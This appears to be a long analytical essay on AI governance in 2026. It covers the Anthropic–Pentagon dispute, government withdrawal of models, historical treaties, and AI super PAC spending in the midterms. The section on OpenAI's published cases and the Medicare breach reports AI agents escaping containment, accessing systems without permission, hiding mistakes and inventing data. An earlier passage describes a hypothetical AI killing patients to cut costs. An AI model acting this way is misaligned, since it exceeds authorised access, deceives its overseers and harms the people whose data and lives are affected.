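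Anthropic's best reply is that declining to sell something is not a veto. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. A manufacturer may also know better than its customers where its product fails, and the warning that Claude could not safely control weapons was partly an engineering judgment.

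Nobody in the case disputed the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else. The democratic argument supports that right, but it does not justify officials damaging the company's other business. The "any lawful use" clause also came from a memo by an appointed secretary, not from voters or their representatives. The argument would be stronger if Congress had debated autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and decided how the military could use AI. Anthropic would then have been defying a democratic decision instead of filling a gap in the law with its own policy.

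The D.C. Circuit ruling makes it riskier for companies to fill such gaps. Anthropic says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic is arguing its own case, and the law still requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But if judges defer heavily on both points, the requirement may not restrain a secretary much.

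### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its limits as company policy, but they did not bind the military. A complete victory in court could protect Anthropic's freedom to refuse, but it would not impose those limits on the military, because the Pentagon could still choose another developer.

The refusal cost Anthropic business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. The Pentagon's leverage therefore came more from its influence over everyone who wanted to keep working with it than from its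 own spending.

Anthropic had some leverage because the government evidently valued its technology too much to avoid it altogether. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and in April, while the litigation continued, the company discussed its new cybersecurity model, Mythos, with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. This leverage helped Anthropic keep talking to the government, but it did not get the company's two restrictions back into a Pentagon contract.

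Anthropic's court victories also gave it only limited relief. In March, Lin blocked the February orders and the first designation, but the Pentagon's chief technology officer said at the time that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It reasoned that financial harm to one company weighed less than judicial interference in military procurement "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

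Under the two final rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. Some companies may go further than the law requires. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

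On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects them to agree because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government would probably appeal against Lin's decision in San Francisco.

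### Early access and the withdrawal of two models

The government, which had wanted fewer limits on AI in the Pentagon dispute, began imposing its own in June 2026. Early that month, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, describes the procedure it set up. National-security agencies would build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. A developer could then ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify, give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order says none of this is a mandatory licence.

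Officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but failed to persuade it. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to stop all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic said it had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying.

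The legal basis was American export control law, which can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. This is a strained basis for withdrawing a model, according to a Harvard Law Review essay, partly because the outputs a customer might obtain do not exist yet. The Commerce Department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have covered model weights.

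Cato Institute (2026) objects that developers now have to guess which law officials will stretch next. This uncertainty can lead companies to obey requests the government might be unable to enforce in court. Anthropic got both models back online on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

OpenAI cooperated with the government. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not want such vetting to become the norm, but called it the best way to reach wider access.

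The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as proof that the executive order had created an involuntary approval system. Lawfare's analysis is similar. The cases show that a company has good reason to treat an official request as an order, because the government can take a finished product off the market within hours. However, two cases in one month are not enough to establish that every developer needs permission for every release.

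These events complicate the claim that military rivalry leads states to protect their developers. RANE warns that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors, the argument politicians have often used against regulation. The administration accepted that risk when it was worried about what particular models could do, and it acted without waiting for a major accident. Rivalry with China may therefore lead a government to seek control over its developers as much as to shield them.

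### Control without public participation

More government control does not necessarily give the public more say. The government used its power in February to remove restrictions on military AI and in June to restrict commercial AI. Citizens' groups had no formal part in either decision. Hegseth wrote the contract rule, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, according to Axios. A different secretary could reverse either policy without a vote in Congress.

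The rules for early access are also secret. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Three months later, it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

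Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If officials published the exact exercises in a cyber test, developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. There seems to be less danger in publishing which models qualify, how long a review may take, who decides and how a company can challenge the decision. Ordinary licensing systems usually disclose this information. An unofficial system can delay developers about as much while giving outsiders nothing to examine.

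Secrecy also makes it easier to misuse the power to hold up a release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that an administration with this power could extract concessions from a developer, including ones that restrict free speech. An official could also ask for better military terms in return for a quick approval. These are warnings about incentives, not claims about what happened in June. But while the rules are secret, outsiders would struggle to tell an honest safety review from such a deal.

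The thousand participants in the European Union's Code of Practice could comment on drafts, read the final text and see which companies had signed it, though they had no vote. The American framework gives the public none of these opportunities. Much of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's negotiations comes from emails and declarations that Anthropic's lawsuits made public, and OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 produced no such record.

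## Whether strong rules need a disaster first

Pessimists about AI governance argue that enough political power to restrain developers and armies will come only after a disaster. They assume both that disasters produce strong rules and that nothing else does. Past crises can show how often disasters lead to rules, but testing whether a disaster is necessary requires looking at rules that governments adopted without one.

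Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) come close to endorsing both beliefs in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the wealth of private companies make binding global agreement almost impossible at present. They don't want a crisis, but they expect rapid progress only when the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore, for example after AI failures freeze financial markets. Their claim concerns fast, binding, worldwide rules, so a regional law such as the EU AI Act doesn't refute it.

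Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public attention to a problem and creates a chance for new rules. Such an event can temporarily offset the disadvantage Olson saw in large groups, because millions of people start to care about the same problem without a campaign to persuade them. Thomas Birkland, who compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), found that the political effect also depends on whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

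### Three crises and what followed them

The Chatham House study examines three crises from outside AI. Of these, the 2008 financial crisis produced the most rules. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, and officials understood how the failures spread. They could act through central banks, finance ministries and the G20, a forum of large economies. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks and agreed on Basel III, which makes banks hold more capital against losses. Regulators also began to score the largest banks on their importance to the financial system, and those above a threshold automatically face stricter supervision.

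WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and did about $8 billion of damage worldwide. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority or a plan to act.

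COVID-19 shows that the size of a disaster does not determine the strength of the rules that follow. The pandemic killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 million to 36 million. Yet governments argued over where the virus came from and whom to blame. Many people distrusted the experts, and countries competed for vaccines even though all of them would have gained from controlling the disease together. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything. Its members have since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but Chatham House finds that the agreement's provisions on sharing vaccines and paying for preparations are either missing or non-binding.

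From these cases the study derives conditions under which a crisis is likely to bring useful and lasting change.

| Condition | 2008 financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes, a known software flaw | No, governments disputed the origin |
| Harm shared by the major powers | Yes | Partly, it spread at random | Yes, but they put national interests first |
| Trusted expertise | Yes, central bankers | Yes, in Britain | No, expertise became political |
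| Existing institutions | Strong | Strong in Britain, weak internationally | Weak |
| Main result | New international banking rules | National reforms | Little binding international change |

Three cases cannot show which of the four conditions matters most, since the financial crisis met all four and the pandemic failed most of them. Nuclear accidents add some support. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency had two treaties ready within five months. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same maximum severity rating, governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. Even the Chernobyl treaties covered only warning and helping neighbours, not how to build a safe reactor.

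An AI disaster might not meet these conditions. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it judges that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public has lost interest. Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, concludes that people will recognise an AI disaster only if campaigners have explained the danger beforehand.

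The scenario is hypothetical. Investigators might trace a failure faster if all the hospitals used one supplier, but the opacity of large models and companies' control of the records would slow them down. The United States and China might also suspect each other of sabotage.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for a crisis by drafting treaties in advance, giving AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and setting up hotlines and ways to shut models down. Governments would have to fund these measures and companies would have to cooperate before any disaster happened, so people who expect a disaster to break the deadlock still need political power beforehand.

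### How a crisis can make matters worse

A crisis weakens vetoes, including those that protect people from their own government. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government enacted the Patriot Act, which it later used to justify collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The public did not learn of the programme until 2013. After an AI disaster, a government could take control of the most capable models and use them in secret. Smaller countries might have no say in the new rules, as Chatham House observes happened to poorer countries after the 2008 financial crisis.

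A disaster can also speed up a race. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) distinguishes a warning shot, a catastrophe that makes people more worried about future ones, from a "Sputnik moment", when a country realises that a competitor has an ability it lacks. One event can be both. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, Chesterman's example of a crisis leading to control, only in 1957, when both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs. A cyberattack in which an AI crippled a country would show how dangerous the technology was, but also how useful it could be to an attacker.

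A disaster may also turn the public against the wrong technology. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that strengthened European opposition to genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. An AI disaster might likewise lead to strict rules for chatbots while a more dangerous system stayed secret.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

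The Chatham House cases cannot show whether strong rules need a disaster first, because all three began with a crisis. Arms control and environmental law provide better tests.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Pressure for a ban had grown since March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died that year. A month after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and in 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition from more than 9,000 scientists.

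The campaigners had evidence that no government could classify. Volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth, and in 1961 researchers reported that the teeth contained rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive substance from nuclear tests. The campaign doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, their own reason to reduce tensions. The 1954 accident was too small to count as a major disaster, and the missile crisis was a near miss. A sceptic could still reply that everyone already knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima.

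The armed forces gave up less than the campaigners wanted. They could still test underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Negotiations for a complete ban failed partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere afterwards.

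The comparison with AI fails mainly on detection. Instruments in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, so each side could check on the other without inspections, but they cannot reveal what a rival is doing with a secret model. Outsiders also have nothing like the baby teeth to help them study a model that a company uses only internally.

### The Montreal Protocol of 1987

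The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. US regulators banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the chemical industry resisted wider limits for years.

AI Impacts credits the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole with both the Montreal Protocol and the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty that preceded it. But governments adopted the convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery. The hole did add urgency to the talks in Montreal. It was a focusing event without visible victims, and scientists were still confirming that CFCs had caused it when governments signed the protocol.

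Scientists, the UN Environment Programme and American environmental groups supplied much of the pressure for the Montreal Protocol. Within the Reagan administration, which usually opposed regulation, Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and a limit would create a market for the more expensive substitutes it hoped to sell. The protocol at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and governments later tightened this to a phase-out.

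Unlike DuPont, Anthropic and OpenAI cannot offer customers a harmless substitute that does the same work, and models are their main business. Google is a little closer to DuPont's position because it earns most of its money from advertising. But it would fall behind its rivals if it stopped developing models, whereas DuPont's competitors faced the same limits as DuPont.

### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

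In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in the 1980s. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, laser specialists and military lawyers. They could draw on accidental eye injuries and on medical knowledge of how blindness affects people's lives. Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes in 1995. That September, a few weeks before the treaty conference, the Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban. It also cancelled a rifle-mounted laser system.

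Armies gave up only lasers designed to blind people, which few of them had come to depend on. They kept lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable sensors, and the treaty does not ban blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate use.

Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where Russia and the United States have since obstructed a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's consensus rule already applied in 1995, so it doesn't make agreement impossible. But the major powers were willing to do without blinding lasers, while many armed forces expect autonomous weapons to be central to future wars. Autonomy is also harder to police than a laser built to blind, because it may be only a software setting.

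These treaties show that binding rules on powerful industries and armies do not require a major accident first. But in each case those who had to comply kept most of what they valued, so the treaties do not show that campaigners can impose any rule they like without an accident. They are better precedents for incident reporting, or for a ban on AI that can launch nuclear weapons, than for a long halt to frontier development.

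### OpenAI's published cases

The AI incidents of 2026 were notable but fell short of a major accident. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, gained access to computers without permission and embarrassed governments, but caused no known deaths.

*OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, records unauthorised access at companies including Hugging Face and Modal. After outsiders exposed another case, OpenAI said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that it was working with dozens of regulators, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

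On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of AI misbehavior and a framework for disclosing others. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that they included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission. OpenAI also said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By mid-October it had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had rated two of the latest four "critical" but took months to find and disclose them.

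OpenAI itself has linked its disclosure framework to the incidents, which is good evidence that the incidents changed its behaviour. But OpenAI wrote the framework and can rewrite it. Outside Australia, no government is known to have penalised the company or passed a law because of these cases.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending breached a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Comparing the dates of these events with earlier policy announcements helps to distinguish policies the breach caused from those that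 only came after it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The government shelves ten planned mandatory "guardrails" for AI |
| 19 June 2026 | The agent breaches the portal |
| 15 July | The government announces that it will legislate national AI standards |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
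| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

The government did not yet know about the breach when it decided in July to legislate, so the breach cannot explain that decision. The decision was a large change of course from December, when the government paused work on the guardrails, as business wanted (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). *AI in Australia's interests*, the Prime Minister's July announcement, concentrates on making large data centres pay for their own power and giving artists control over the use of their work. Concerns about energy bills and copyright had moved the government towards binding rules without any disaster.

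The breach probably changed what the government planned to put in the law. Under the November plan, the new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review it had ordered because of the breach. One was to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm.

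These proposals closely address the failures in the OpenAI case, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the regulator as a response to it. However, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) notes that the government had been talking about tighter regulation before it disclosed the breach. The government had also set up an AI Safety Institute and promised consumer protections. It might have added some of these powers without the breach, though perhaps more slowly.

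Albanese called the direct effects "minor", but his government proposed a regulator within two months of learning of the breach. It helped that OpenAI admitted responsibility, that the target was a public service Australians know well, and that a plan to legislate was already under way. OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament in October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

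The legal consequences for OpenAI are less certain. *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says* (Combs, 2026) reported Albanese's statement in September that the company would face them. By November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, and the government had not said how large the new penalties would be. Parliament will not consider the legislation until 2027, which gives companies time to lobby after public attention has faded.

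The agency that runs the portal learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI sent almost three months later, and it didn't notice the email for another day. A company can therefore prevent an incident from becoming a focusing event by keeping it secret. Mandatory reporting would help officials respond to breaches and give voters and legislators evidence for stronger rules.

### Demonstrations of cyber capability

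Public demonstrations of what AI can do in cybersecurity led mostly to advice. Cyber Daily reported that security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to fix software faster, remove unnecessary access and rehearse their response to an attack. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies to address long-neglected security basics, and said they did not need the most advanced models to protect themselves. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* names Anthropic's Claude Mythos as one of those models. Both sets of advice cite AI as a reason to act, so the causal link is clear, but neither restricts AI developers.

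Australia also responded directly, and defensively, when researchers used AI in October to find critical flaws in a popular programming language. It took several government websites offline for repairs, according to Information Age.

The US government went further in its June executive order on early access to new models, which provided for classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order came about two months after Anthropic had discussed Mythos with White House officials. The focus on cyber abilities makes it likely that Mythos influenced the order, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If it did influence the order, demonstrations of capability did more to bring developers under government control than OpenAI's reports of misconduct did. This may be because American security agencies already had experts on cyberattacks and the authority to deal with them, while no agency had a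 clear duty to respond when an AI agent hid its mistakes during training.

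## Public opinion, elections and campaign money

Australia's government decided to legislate on AI before it knew of any serious incident, partly because of concern about energy bills. Voters may therefore be able to get limits on developers without a disaster. But people can favour regulation for years without ever basing their vote on it.

Suppose 70,000 of a district's 100,000 voters favour a strict AI law and 30,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would switch candidates over the issue, a politician who backs the law gains 700 voters and loses 1,500. Opinion surveys usually measure how many people favour a law, but politicians worry about how many would switch candidates over it. Public support influences politicians only when enough people would act on it and politicians know this.

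### Culpepper's argument about salience

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) why business often gets its way in democracies, and when it doesn't. His main variable is salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to an issue compared with others. He studied rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules help decide who controls large companies, but few voters followed them, and organised managers usually got the outcome they wanted.

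Managers lobbied and sat on the informal groups that drafted rules, and legislators and journalists respected their expertise. These advantages depend on other people's lack of interest. Once voters care about an issue, politicians can gain by opposing business and have a reason to learn the subject, and journalists start looking for other experts. Executive pay made many voters angry, and managers had much less control over the politics of that issue.

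Much AI regulation has resembled Culpepper's quiet politics. Model providers had their own workshops during the drafting of the EU Code of Practice, and legislators everywhere depend on companies for technical advice. If Culpepper is right, more public attention would weaken the companies' position even if they kept their advantages in money and knowledge.

However, public attention would have to last as long as the rule-making. Voters may notice whether a legislature passes an AI law but ignore the later argument over which models it covers, where companies can win back what they lost in the main vote. Attention to one AI issue also may not help with another. Anger about electricity bills, for example, gives a politician little reason to study how a company tests an unreleased model.

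### What people in seven countries prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to measure which kinds of AI regulation people want. In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random and ask which they prefer. The pattern of choices shows how much each feature matters. This is more informative than asking people whether they like safety, because almost everyone would say yes.

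In December 2025 a survey company questioned 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then judged proposals for each. Every proposal either promoted innovation or protected safety, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

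Respondents chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation about 56% of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap was roughly four times as large as the preference for governments over companies or for international over national rules. On average, respondents rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale, so they disagreed mostly about how to regulate AI rather than whether to regulate it.

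The results are less encouraging for supporters of a global agreement, for which American and Chinese participation matters most. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The Chinese preference for safety was also not statistically significant.

Highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, but were keener on government authority over companies. Senior officials and legislators mostly belong to this group, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety.

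Political ideology did not affect support for regulation or the preference for safety. Politicians of any party could therefore take up the issue without offending their own side. But voters cannot express a view on the issue through their choice of party unless the parties take different positions.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current regulation does not match what citizens want, particularly in the United States. The experiment supports this as a claim about preferences, but it does not show how strong those preferences are, because participants did not have to give up anything for safety or rank AI against the cost of living. The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide some evidence of how strong they are.

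### The campaign networks and their donors

Most of the AI money in those elections went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The first large network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

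A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Its largest known backer is Anthropic, which has given $40 million to an associated nonprofit. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can keep allies in Congress whichever party wins.

Two smaller groups took a more partisan approach and attacked candidates over their records on AI.

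| Group | Main backers or leaders | Aim | Record in competitive general-election races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Light regulation under one national law | Lost three out of three |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
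| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | Make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, among others | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | All six targets lost |

Just before the election, Curi (2026) noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two large networks' advertisements largely avoided AI. On Culpepper's account, this makes sense for Leading the Future, because a group that wants light regulation gains little by reminding voters that they want strict regulation. It can attack a candidate on some other subject, and other politicians will still understand why. This makes the election an odd test of public opinion, since many voters who saw the advertisements would not have known that AI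 was the reason for them.

### The New York primary

The most expensive election contest over AI was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

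Leading the Future defeated a prominent author of AI regulation while spending little more than half as much as its opponents. The victory did less for its policy goals, because the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted stronger AI rules could choose either candidate, so the result is weak evidence of whether the electorate wanted them.

Leading the Future may have cared more about warning other legislators. A super PAC doesn't have to defeat everyone it opposes if the fear of an $8 million campaign stops others from proposing laws. But the warning weakened when a rival network showed it would spend even more to defend such candidates.

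In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. By Sledge's count, which is slightly lower than Stan's, $21.3 million of that went toward supporting or opposing Bores. The networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was.

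### How much the super PACs spent

Two trackers give different totals for the whole election. Transformer's campaign-finance tracker, which Gage uses, shows $72.3 million in independent expenditures (money spent for or against candidates without their involvement) that AI-focused super PACs had reported to the Federal Election Commission by 6 November. Tech Influence Watch, run by the writer Molly White, shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

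The $6.7 million difference is probably because the trackers include different groups and reports. In the South Carolina Senate race alone, the official records behind the lower total showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. Super PACs had to file another set of reports by 3 December, so both totals may change.

Of the $72.3 million, groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. Olson's theory of collective action would not predict this, because the beneficiaries of regulation are spread across the whole population. One reason is that a few wealthy donors, including an AI company and its staff, paid for much of the campaign for stricter rules on the public's behalf.

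None of these figures measures donations. Adding donations to the trackers' totals would count some money twice and include other money that never reached a campaign. Leading the Future's $100 million was announced backing, and the network still had just over $20 million in the bank after the election. Anthropic's $40 million went to a nonprofit on the condition, Sledge reports, that it not pay for elections.

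### South Carolina and the general election

Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general-election race supported Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. The Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements about "Data Center Darline", which presented Graham as more interested in the president's data centre than in the cost of living. Andrews won in a state that Republicans had held for decades. Candidates backed by Leading the Future also lost two competitive House races, in Montana and North Carolina, but won many safe seats.

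Super PACs can make their records look better by supporting candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency super PACs that Leading the Future resembles. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to supporting candidates who lost. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, from returning to the Senate, but he won.

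This matters because much of these networks' influence comes from legislators' fear of them, as White argues. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future says it will continue for several elections, and legislators who have just watched it lose may still not want to be its next target.

### Why the results do not show that AI decided the election

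Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, gaining more than 40 House seats. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including one in Kansas, where they had not won a Senate race since 1932. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes their voters as united against President Trump but divided over which issues matter most. Because Democrats did well almost everywhere, most groups that attacked Republicans will look successful.

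Every candidate that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed lost. Gage counts 11 defeats out of 11, but both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican in Ohio, so there were 10 targets, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing anyway, there was about a 39% chance that all of them would lose. The actual chance would be higher, because a national swing tends to defeat vulnerable candidates together.

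The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat, but this is only one race, and he could have lost for other reasons.

Public First's results are a better comparison because the same network supported candidates of both parties. Its Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. Most of its Republicans lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th District, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First. Candidates' party predicted who won much better than their position on AI did.

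Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI "boosters", based on the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress on AI policy. Showing that support for AI hurt them would require a comparison with Republicans who kept their seats. If most Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, most of the losers would be too, whatever voters thought of AI.

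The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Democrats thought the subject would help them. They broadcast advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

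Candidates' beliefs can change policy even if few voters prompted them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, which suggests that public opposition had some influence before anybody voted. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the change did not guarantee victory.

### What the exit polls measured

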